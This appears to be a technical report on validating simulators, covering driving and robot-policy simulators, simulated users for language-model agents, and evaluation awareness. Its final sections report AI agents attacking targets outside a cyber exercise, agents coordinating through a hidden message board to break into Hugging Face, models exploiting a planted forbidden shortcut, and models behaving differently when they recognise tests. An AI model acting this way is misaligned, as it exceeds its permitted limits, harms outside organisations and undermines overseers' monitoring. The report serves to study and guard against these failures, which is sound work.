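The EU set out its requirements in 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. It names five properties of a simulation toolchain:

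- its capability, including the risks of relying on it
- how accurately it reproduces the target data
- how sound its data and algorithms are
- what training and experience its users need
- how well it fits the operating conditions and the assessment in question.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to document where the input data came from, check the code and its numerical errors, analyse which inputs affect the result most, validate the toolchain against real measurements and describe the remaining uncertainty. It doesn't set one accuracy threshold for every simulator. The manufacturer chooses how to measure agreement between simulated and real results and has to justify that choice.

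### Four measures of agreement

Most published checks compare success rates for several policies instead of individual pairs of runs. Let $q_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, $\hat{q}_i$ its simulated success rate, and $N$ the number of policies.

Mean bias is the average error, with its sign:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{q}_i - q_i\right).$$

Pearson correlation measures how close the points $(q_i, \hat{q}_i)$ lie to a rising straight line. It equals 1 if they lie exactly on one, whatever its slope. Spearman correlation, used earlier in this report's comparisons of rankings, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no policies tie and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of policy $i$, it equals

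$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, takes account of how much a ranking mistake costs. For each policy, it finds the other policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real difference in success rate among them. It then averages these values over all policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,\left|q_i - q_j\right|\cdot\mathbf{1}\!\left[(\hat{q}_i < \hat{q}_j) \neq (q_i < q_j)\right].$$

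The bracketed term is 1 if the simulator gets the order of $i$ and $j$ wrong and 0 otherwise. An MMRV of 0 means a perfect ranking.

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 30% of real trials, and in 50%, 55% and 10% of simulated ones. The simulator swaps the best two, so the squared rank differences are 1, 1 and 0, and $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. The real success rates of the swapped policies differ by 0.2, so each has a violation of 0.2. The third policy has none, so the MMRV is $(0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 \approx 0.13$. The table also includes results from two other simulators for the same three policies.

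| Simulated success rates | Mean bias | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.55, 0.10 | −0.18 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 | −0.28 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45, 0.60, 0.65 | 0 | −0.92 | −1 | 0.43 |

A small average bias is not evidence that a simulator ranks policies well, or vice versa. The simulator in the second row halves every success rate but still ranks the policies perfectly. The one in the third row has no average bias, because its errors cancel, but it ranks the policies in reverse.

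A tester choosing one policy from a list should look at Spearman correlation and MMRV. MMRV better indicates how much performance a wrong choice would lose, since swapping two nearly equal policies hardly raises it. Pearson correlation matters if the tester wants to know whether a large improvement in simulation means a large one in reality. To claim that a policy succeeds 80% of the time, the tester needs both the bias and the errors for individual policies to be small. Deciding whether to release a car also requires a count of the failures the simulator missed, which none of these four measures includes.

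All three ranking measures can improve if the tester adds a policy that is easy to rank. With a fourth policy that fails every trial in both simulation and reality, the simulator in the first row still ranks the wrong policy first, but it now has a Pearson correlation of 0.93, a Spearman correlation of 0.8 and an MMRV of 0.10.

### Three robot simulators against the same real trials

The most direct comparison of simulators so far is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026). It tests five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and an instruction in words and output robot movements: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7. Each policy attempted nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up, opening and closing objects, on a real robot arm and in three simulators (VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM).

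The researchers varied the tasks by changing the lighting or the image, moving the objects, rewording the instruction, or swapping in objects the policy had not seen. They ran each policy 20 times in simulation and 5 times in reality for each task and type of change. The whole study took 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The first four columns of numbers show the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings.

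| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | Unseen objects | Average Spearman | Average Pearson | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |

REALM has the best average on all three measures. SIMPLER has no setting for unseen objects, so its average covers only three types of change, and it also lacks two of the nine tasks. On the three types that all the simulators share, the average Spearman correlations are 0.7 for REALM, 0.6 for VLA-Arena and 0.4 for SIMPLER, so the ranking stays the same.

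REALM leads VLA-Arena only because of the vision changes. Without them, VLA-Arena is slightly ahead on all three measures, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.77 against REALM's 0.73. A tester who only wanted the best policy would have done equally well with either simulator, because both ranked π0.5 first for all four types of change, which was right for three of them.

The real ranking is uncertain too. Each policy had 45 real runs per type of change, five on each of nine tasks. If two policies each succeed about half the time, their measured rates will typically differ by around 10 percentage points by chance alone. Some of the disagreements may therefore come from chance errors in the real ranking, which no simulator could have predicted.

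### How often chance gives 0.7

Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways. A simulator that picked a ranking at random would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more with the real ranking in 14 of the 120 cases (11.7%). It would reach 0.9 or more in 4.2% of cases and match the real ranking exactly in 0.8%. A correlation of 0.7 on a single set of five policies is therefore weak evidence that the simulator works.

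REALM's 0.7 is an average over four lists, which makes it better evidence, though it's hard to say by how much. If the lists were independent, random rankings would average at least 0.7 only about 0.2% of the time. But they involve the same five policies, and REALM gave exactly the same ranking for three of the four lists. One random ranking used for all four lists would average at least 0.7 against these real rankings 5% of the time (6 of the 120 possible rankings). So REALM probably does better than chance, but the study can't show that it would beat VLA-Arena on another five policies. The researchers warn against reading their results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

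### Failing for the same reasons

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* also examines whether each simulator reveals the same policy weaknesses as real-world tests. For each policy, it gives the least damaging type of change a sensitivity of 0 and the most damaging a sensitivity of 1, and places the others between them according to success rate.

| | Vision | Layout | Language | Unseen objects |
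|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – |

Unseen objects hurt performance most on the real robot. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have concluded that moving the objects was the main problem and might have collected the wrong training data. Finding a policy's weaknesses is a separate use from ranking policies, and there should be evidence that a simulator can do it before anyone relies on the results.

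The study reports that simulators with better rankings also reproduced the weaknesses better, which is plausible but based on three simulators. REALM's layout result also comes from a modified version. The original moved only the objects around the target, so the researchers altered it to move the target as well.

To check whether mismatched objects explained the differences between simulators, the researchers replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hotdog. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies didn't. They conclude that the simulator's fidelity matters more than the exact object. The result makes it unlikely that the banana caused the differences, but one task in one simulator can't show that fidelity is the cause.

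### Adapting the policy to the simulator

A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator because the simulated images differ from those it was trained on. The same study therefore fine-tuned the policies briefly on demonstrations recorded in REALM and tested them again. The average Spearman correlation with the real results rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and the Pearson correlation from 0.785 to 0.878. The MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015, and the average error in the sensitivities from 0.110 to 0.041.

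Fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement between simulated and real sensitivities. With 20, the agreement was worse than with no fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since a policy trained too much on one simulated task may barely respond to changes such as a reworded instruction.

A drawback of this method is that fine-tuning slightly changes the policy being tested. Some policies got worse at some tasks after fine-tuning, even though agreement with real results improved overall. It is also hard to know how many demonstrations to use without real results to compare against. A tester who picks the number that gives the best correlation needs new real trials to measure that correlation fairly.

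Fine-tuning also affects comparisons between simulators. Ranawaka and colleagues compared their own system, SimFoundry, with PolaRiS, using the same policies without fine-tuning. PolaRiS's mean Pearson correlation was more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's. But the developers of PolaRiS get better correlations by briefly fine-tuning policies on its simulated data. The result therefore favours SimFoundry for policies used as they are, but doesn't show which simulator is better when each is used as its developers intended.

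### What a high correlation can hide

SimFoundry reports a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks, which are among the best figures for a physics-based robot simulator. Ranawaka and colleagues used five ready-made policies for the four easier tasks, and three policies fine-tuned on 50 real demonstrations per task for the harder ones. If three policies' simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, their Pearson correlation would still exceed 0.91 about 14% of the time. The correlation for any one of the harder tasks is therefore weak evidence of a real relationship, but the average over all seven tasks is good evidence.

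Combining tasks in one calculation gives more data points but can hide whether the simulator distinguishes better methods from worse ones. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods for teaching robots from videos of people. It pools four tasks and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.89, a Spearman correlation of 0.85 and an MMRV of 0.06 between simulated and real success rates. But some tasks are much harder than others. Placing a mug on a plate succeeded in 57–82% of simulated runs, and fitting a ring onto a peg in 2–35%. Differences between the tasks account for about 73% of the variation in simulated success rates. A simulator that reproduced only these differences, and not those between methods, could still get a high correlation. Testers should therefore check the correlation within each task before using such a simulator to choose a method.

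Xiao and colleagues also trained separate policies for the two settings, one on simulated robot demonstrations for the simulator and another on real demonstrations for the real robot. Their result supports using the simulator to compare training methods, which is what they built it for, but it doesn't show that the simulator can predict how a particular trained policy will do on the real robot.

### Right choice, wrong rate

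Nishizawa and colleagues provide the clearest example of a simulator that is good for comparing policies but poor for estimating their success rates. They reconstructed three workspaces with Gaussian splatting and tested two candidate policies on each of three tasks: moving a cup, putting a roll of tape in a box, and putting a pen in a box. Each policy had 20 real and 80 simulated runs in each workspace. The simulation correctly identified the better policy in eight of the nine comparisons, a result that random guessing would match only 2% of the time. But the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by 31 percentage points on average.

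The one wrong choice may not be a mistake, since the two policies succeeded in 8 and 7 of their 20 real runs, too close to show which is better. However, the second policy succeeded in 74% of its simulated runs and only 35% of its real ones, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. One of the eight correct choices was also lucky, since the two policies in that comparison succeeded in 15 and 14 out of 80 simulated runs.

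The simulator deliberately simplifies the physics of gripping. When both fingers touch an object, the software attaches it to the gripper so that it never slips. This avoids a known flaw in the physics engine, which lets held objects slide slowly out of the grip. But it also removes the real failures in which a robot loses its grip, so a tester who cared about dropped objects would have to rule this simulator out, however high its ranking score.

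Nishizawa and colleagues then deliberately damaged the reconstructed backgrounds, leaving the physics unchanged. They cut holes in the ceiling, added floating specks or bent the table surface. The robot works at a table, but its wrist cameras have very wide lenses that take in the ceiling. In one comparison, the larger hole cut the better policy's successes from 25 to 7 out of 80, while the other policy went from 1 to 4. The better policy still ranked first, but the difference was now small enough to be chance. Across all nine comparisons, holes and specks reduced the number of correct choices from eight to seven. Rebuilding the scenes from a single forward view per frame, with a random 30% of the frames left out, reduced it to six.

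Nishizawa and colleagues tested whether five image-quality scores could predict when a damaged scene would still rank the policies correctly. The best score was right in 32 of 45 decisions, while trusting every scene would have been right in 35. The test was hard because only ten of the rankings were wrong and thresholds learned on two workspaces were applied to a third. Still, the results don't support replacing real trials with image-quality scores.

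### World models and real leaderboards

Jeon and colleagues applied the same measures to their generative world model, RoboWorld. They compared the average scores of eight policies in RoboWorld with the leaderboard of RoboArena, a large benchmark that tests robot policies in real environments. The Pearson correlation was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation was 0.970.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for this correlation, because only 23 of the 40,320 possible rankings of eight policies reach a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Jeon and colleagues also found that the correlation rose as they ran more trials, so a test with fewer trials in the same world model would be a poorer guide.

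Part of the agreement comes from how policies are scored. When a pass-or-fail score replaced the 0-to-5 scale, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.922. Partial credit helps because it separates policies that fail early from those that nearly succeed. Ranawaka and colleagues saw a similar effect in a physics-based simulator, where scoring sub-tasks separately raised the mean Pearson correlation from 0.90 to 0.95.

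RoboWorld's scores are not success rates, so the high correlation does not measure bias. The correlation compares totals over many tasks, so the model could misjudge one task without changing the total much. The model also learned from data recorded with the same type of robot set-up that RoboArena uses, so the result may not hold for other robots.

Jeon and colleagues then edited the starting images so that the robot appeared in places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel or an operating theatre. They found that the scores in these scenes still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and suggest that the method could assess policies before deployment in such places. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary environments, and nobody ran the policies in a real mine tunnel, where dust or poor light might change the ranking. The high correlation shows that the model ranks the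 policies in much the same way after the scenery changes. This could be because the ranking would also stay the same in the real places, or because the model fails to reproduce what is difficult about a mine.

### A ladder of evidence for world models

According to Oefinger and colleagues, existing procedures for accepting simulators assume that engineers built the simulator from known physics and can check its components separately. A world model has no separate brake model to compare with test-track measurements. They therefore propose five levels of evidence, and a model has to satisfy each level before anyone can claim that it meets the next.

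| Level | What the tester may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks plausible; its verdicts carry no weight | Image and motion quality scores |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Tests with commanded actions |
| L2, envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid within stated conditions and up to a stated length of run | Checks against real behaviour, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
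| L3, failure-attributable | Failures outside those conditions can be traced to the simulator or the policy | Real failure data and a method for separating the two causes |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | A good result in simulation predicts a good result in reality, within the stated conditions | Measured correlation between simulated and real results |

The case for separating L0 from L1 comes from a test by Oefinger and colleagues of two driving models, in which Vista produced better-looking video than Epona but followed commands less well. Vista's lead in video quality was even clearer on a measure designed to give more weight to motion, where it scored 51.6 and Epona scored 86.1 (lower is better). The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the Vista videos came from an earlier benchmark, while Oefinger and colleagues generated the Epona videos with an adapter.

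The ladder is a proposal, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it in the form given here. Oefinger and colleagues applied only L0, L1 and one component of L2, which measures how far into a run a model keeps following commands. They didn't check the models against real vehicle dynamics, build the detector that L2 requires, or test L3 or L4. They also say that the order of the levels is an open question, as is whether the five are enough.

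The lower levels are easy to pass. A model passes L1 if it follows commands significantly more often than chance. Vista passed even though only a third of its videos showed the commanded manoeuvre. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a physics-based car simulator, so L1 is more useful for ruling out models than for showing that they can be trusted.

L4 requires the kind of evidence that Jeon and colleagues collected, but a strong correlation isn't enough. The developer would also have to state which scenes and actions the correlation covers, and the model would have to reject all others. That requirement seems sensible for the mine tunnel, but it would be hard to meet in practice because, as Oefinger and colleagues note, no general method yet exists for defining a world model's limits and reliably detecting inputs outside them.

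## Testing language-model agents against simulated users and tools

A customer-service agent's environment consists of a customer and a company's computer systems, and a closed-loop test has to simulate both. Testers usually have a second language model, called the user simulator, play the customer from written instructions, because no equation of motion describes how a customer behaves. Ordinary software, or another language model, stands in for the tools, which are the functions the agent calls to look up an order or issue a refund.

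In the notation used for driving, the state $s_t$ is the conversation so far plus the contents of the company's database, and an action $a_t$ is a message or a tool call. The modelled rule $\hat{P}$ combines the user simulator with whatever responds to the tool calls. Scoring the agent's replies on a recorded conversation would be an open-loop test, in which the recorded customer may answer a question that the agent never asked.

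### One customer-service episode

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for such agents, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Suppose that in one retail task a customer wants to return one of two items from a delivered order and find out how much money they will get back. (This task is an illustration.) The test runs as follows.

1. **Set up the episode.** The software loads a database of orders and gives the agent the shop's policies. It gives the user simulator the customer's goal and personal details, which the agent doesn't receive.
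2. **Start the conversation.** The user simulator asks for help with a return. Its prompt tells it to reveal information gradually and not to make anything up, according to Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*.
3. **Let the agent act.** The agent asks for the order number and calls a tool to look it up. The tool is ordinary code that reads the database and returns the record.
4. **Repeat.** The agent asks which item the customer wants to return, and the user simulator answers. The agent then calls the return tool, which changes the order's record.
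5. **Stop.** When the instruction's goal is satisfied, the user simulator outputs a marker that ends the conversation.
6. **Apply the oracle.** The software checks two things, which Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe. The final database must be identical to the single correct one, and the agent's messages must contain the required information, here the refund amount.

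The run fails if the agent returns both items, because the databases then differ, but it passes if the agent returns the right item, even after asking six irritating questions.

People often disagree with this oracle, so an agent's τ-bench score doesn't measure how many customers would be satisfied. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks and then rate the result. These participants said that 70.6% of the conversations the oracle failed were successful, and that 33% of those it passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither judgement is entirely reliable, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's policy forbids, and later audits found errors in some of the tasks and scoring rules.

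### Code or a language model behind the tools

τ-bench's tools are code, so the same call on the same database always returns the same answer. Someone has to write every tool, though, which is impractical for an agent that can run any command on a computer. A language model can produce a plausible answer to any call. The risk is that it contradicts one of its earlier answers, much as an object can vanish from a world model's video.

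OpenAI used the second approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its researchers took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra produce a new one. A language model answered Astra's tool calls and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the original workspace. The test needs no user simulator because only the agent's last turn is new, but it can't show how a user would have responded to that turn.

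To measure realism, OpenAI gave another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the original and simulated versions of each task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The score may reflect Astra's writing style as well as the realism of the emulated tools, because several different models had produced the original versions.

### How simulated users differ from people

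Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 participants with 31 user simulators on the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The table compares the messages people wrote with those written by GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of user messages that | People | GPT-4o |
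|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The software identified most of these features by matching words, so the figures are approximate. Zhou and colleagues also found that simulated users tend to give all the details at once and rarely express annoyance, which they describe as an "easy mode" for the agent.

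Making simulated users behave more like people has proved difficult. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to follow the user's role. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. On 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made some features of GPT-5-mini's messages more human, but the model's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

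The choice of user simulator also affects the score. With GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two equally good agents could therefore score about nine points apart if they were tested with different user simulators.

A simulator can get the average nearly right and still be wrong about most kinds of task. Seshadri and colleagues sorted retail tasks into six levels of difficulty, according to how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, and picked three tasks from each level. They then had people in four countries attempt them. Their measure of error is

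$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\left|q_i - \hat{q}_i\right|,$$

where $q_i$ is the success rate with people at level $i$, $\hat{q}_i$ the rate with simulated users, and $w_i$ the share of the human conversations at that level. For participants in the United States, the average success rate was 45.2%. The simulated average is 50%, because the six levels run evenly from 0% to 100%. The two averages are only about 5 points apart, but the ECE is 15.1 points, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the averages. The agent succeeded with people in 30.8% of attempts at the level where it had always failed in simulation, and in 39.0% at the level where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

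Some of the error at the hardest level probably comes from the sorting, because the agent can fail all five runs of a task it sometimes completes, and the task then counts as impossible.

The simulators also represent some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues report that the agent's success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), while the ECE was 11.7 for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the figure for AAVE speakers comes from only 22 people. An average over simulated users would not show that the agent served one group worse.

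### Deciding like a customer

The people in these studies were also playing assigned roles. Someone told to book a flight won't decide halfway through that the flight isn't worth the money, and τ-bench's simulated user can't abandon its goal either. This matters more when testing an agent that sells something than one that handles returns. Chen therefore distinguishes communicative fidelity, whether the simulator sounds like a person, from decision fidelity, whether it decides like one.

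Let $h$ be the history of a real conversation, $u$ the customer's next message and $\hat{u}$ the message a simulator writes after the same history. A rule $\Phi$ assigns each message to a stage of decision. The simulator has decision fidelity if, for histories drawn from real customers, the stages have the same distribution:

$$\Phi(\hat{u} \mid h) \overset{d}{=} \Phi(u \mid h).$$

A stricter version, conditional decision fidelity, requires the distributions to match separately among customers who eventually buy and those who don't.

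Chen measured this on 2,790 conversations between a language-model sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents looking for partners for their children. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment. The main experiment used 374 of the 2,790 conversations, about half from buyers. At three points in each conversation, a simulator received the real history and the customer's profile and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then assigned the real and simulated messages each a stage: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The bias is the simulated stage minus the real one, so a positive value means that the simulated customer was more interested than the real one.

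| Simulator | Bias, non-buyers | Bias, buyers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, told that it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

Among non-buyers, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of Claude's simulated messages. The share that showed the customer considering the purchase was 21.9% in the real messages and 40.1% in the simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote that they were busy, the simulated parent asked about the price. The simulator therefore exaggerated customers' interest, although the share of messages that showed the customer about to buy was 4.3% in both sets.

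The data in the third row doesn't establish Chen's conclusion that instructions can't solve the problem because the simulator makes customers lose interest without distinguishing those who should. The simulator has only the history, while real customers also know their own intentions. Suppose that after identical histories, half of customers refuse (stage 0) and never buy, and half consider the offer (stage 3) and later buy. A perfect simulator would also produce refusals half the time, so its average stage would be 1.5. Its bias would be +1.5 for non-buyers and −1.5 for buyers, a difference of 3, even though it has decision fidelity by the first definition.

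The third row shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The average bias, weighted by the numbers of buyers and non-buyers in the full data, is about +0.31 for the original simulator and +0.02 for the instructed one. Ordinary simulated customers are therefore too interested, but a simple instruction may correct much of that. Chen's probes test the simulator in open loop, so they don't show how it would behave over a whole conversation.

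Chen's most useful result for testers is that sales pitches swayed simulated customers more than real ones. This result doesn't depend on separating buyers from non-buyers. After a pitch, 45.3% of real customers considered the purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A test with simulated customers would therefore make a pushy agent look much better than it is.

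### What this means for ranking agents

Simulated users can change the ranking of agents if their behavior helps some agents more than others. For example, an agent's skill at clarifying vague requests doesn't help it when simulated customers state everything they want at the start. If the customers never walk away, an agent that pressures them to buy has a large advantage.

Nobody has yet measured how often this changes the ranking of agents in these tests, because both studies of τ-bench had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend first comparing many agents with simulated users. They then recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and reporting whether the ranking holds.

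Tests of automated tutors have the same problem. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on language models, of which 14 used simulated students. They warn that a simulated student can sound realistic but react unrealistically to teaching. For example, if a simulated student solves the next problem whenever the tutor gives away the answer, the test will favour tutors that give away answers. They conclude that any claim about learning needs evidence from real learners.

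### Measuring whether the agent recognises a test

Language models can recognise that they are taking a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result may not apply to real use, even if the simulated user and tools respond exactly as real ones would.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. The models read transcripts from a set of 413 tests and 333 real uses, each followed by questions such as whether a real person was trying to solve an actual problem. A transcript's score was the share of up to five questions to which the model answered "test". The overall measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models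 achieved between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

These figures depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that the best questions for one model could be nearly useless for another. Which model wrote a transcript also affected the score, accounting for 11% of the variation among transcripts of real use. All the models rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models.

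*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether an interaction is a test doesn't show whether it recognised that possibility unprompted during the original task. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, provided that the models answer honestly and the question doesn't prime them.

The other common method is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that this gives a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down, and developers often release only part of the reasoning. Recent figures come from OpenAI's coding simulation and from six staged scenarios in which Apollo Research, a testing organisation, gave models opportunities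 to deceive or sabotage.

| Model and setting | Runs whose reasoning mentions a test |
|---|---|
| Several models, original coding tasks | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's scenarios | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's scenarios, same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's scenarios, maximum effort | 50.6% |

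The first row shows either that models occasionally suspect they are being tested during real use or that the software searching their reasoning makes mistakes. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. It also reports that Mythos 5, a more capable model, recognizes tests at a significant rate but doesn't always put this into words.

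### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The remarks had only a limited effect on the models' behaviour in benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five had a compliance gap of more than 1%.

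Changing what a model writes about being tested may be the wrong approach. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that models trained on documents describing how safety tests work scored as safer on such tests without ever mentioning that they were being tested.

Developers can also suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test and repeat the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to results quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more willing to assist with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the organisation deploying it, with little change elsewhere. The ordinary test may have made the model look safer than it would be in use. Another explanation, offered by Anthropic, is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, including in real requests. The experiment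 can't distinguish between these explanations because suppressing the signals would have the same effect in both cases.

OpenAI tried to account for models recognising the test by leaving out tasks in which either model mentioned one. In the full coding simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. Among the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer. The difference therefore doesn't depend on recognition that the models wrote down, but this method can't exclude runs in which they recognised the test without mentioning it. Apollo Research concluded that a low rate of misbehaviour in its own scenarios was not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three days for testing.

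Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse than it would in a real environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cyber-security exercises in which other language models simulated every tool and the whole internet. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise. Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, these runs don't show that it would attack real targets. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had acted outside their limits after wrongly stating that parts of a real environment were simulated. An agent that misbehaves when it believes it is in a test might therefore also misbehave in a real environment.

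### Making tests harder to recognise

OpenAI bases its coding simulation on real tasks so that the agent is less likely to recognize it as a test. This appears to work fairly well, because the agent mentioned a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 41.1% or more in Apollo's invented scenarios. Realism can't explain the whole difference, since Apollo's scenarios also included incentives to misbehave. The 9.6% rate was still about 13 times the rate in the original traffic. Because that traffic came from other models, OpenAI gives more weight to the 42.6% realism score than to this comparison.

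OpenAI also studies what it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario itself. This includes reasoning about grading, monitoring, and being in a test. The rate of metagaming was almost the same in the coding simulation as in real use, which suggests that the simulation causes little extra metagaming.

Starting from real conversations doesn't remove every clue that the conversation is a test. Li and colleagues took conversations written by one model and had another model rewrite as many as nine of the final messages. However many messages were rewritten, the choice of original model still accounted for 8–11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations appeared. They recommend using real conversations from the same family of models as the one under test.

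### Tests that reached real systems

A language-model agent acts by sending commands, and if its test environment has an unintended connection to the internet, the same commands work on real systems. Simulated driving tests don't carry this risk because the car can't leave the simulator.

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had reached other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board in July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (*OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight*). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cyber-security tests and found three incidents in which its models had reached other organisations' live systems.

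Before the agent starts, the tester should therefore confirm from inside the environment that nothing outside is reachable, instead of relying on a configuration file or an instruction to the agent. When the instructions in AISI's exercise ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number of runs with attacks fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500, but even that rate would be far too high if the targets were real.

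Spot checks would probably not have found Anthropic's incidents. If each involved a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of including any of them. OpenAI now monitors every run in which an Astra model uses tools, including runs in training and tests, and the system alerts people who can stop the run. OpenAI also paused work that didn't meet its new safeguards.

The OpenAI incident also undermines the assumption behind most test statistics that separate runs are independent. If agents can exchange messages, hundreds of runs may amount to one large run, and their pass rate is weak evidence of how a single agent would behave. Isolating the runs from one another is as necessary as isolating them from the internet. In a later test based on the incident, 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs included speculation about other agents and possible contact with them,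 compared with under 4% for Astra.

The oracle should also check what the agent does outside its task. OpenAI writes that very difficult problems from a cyber-security benchmark were central to the Hugging Face incident. It later planted a tempting but forbidden shortcut in the test system surrounding some of the hardest problems. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. An oracle that checked only whether the agent got the answer could have counted a successful break-in as a pass.

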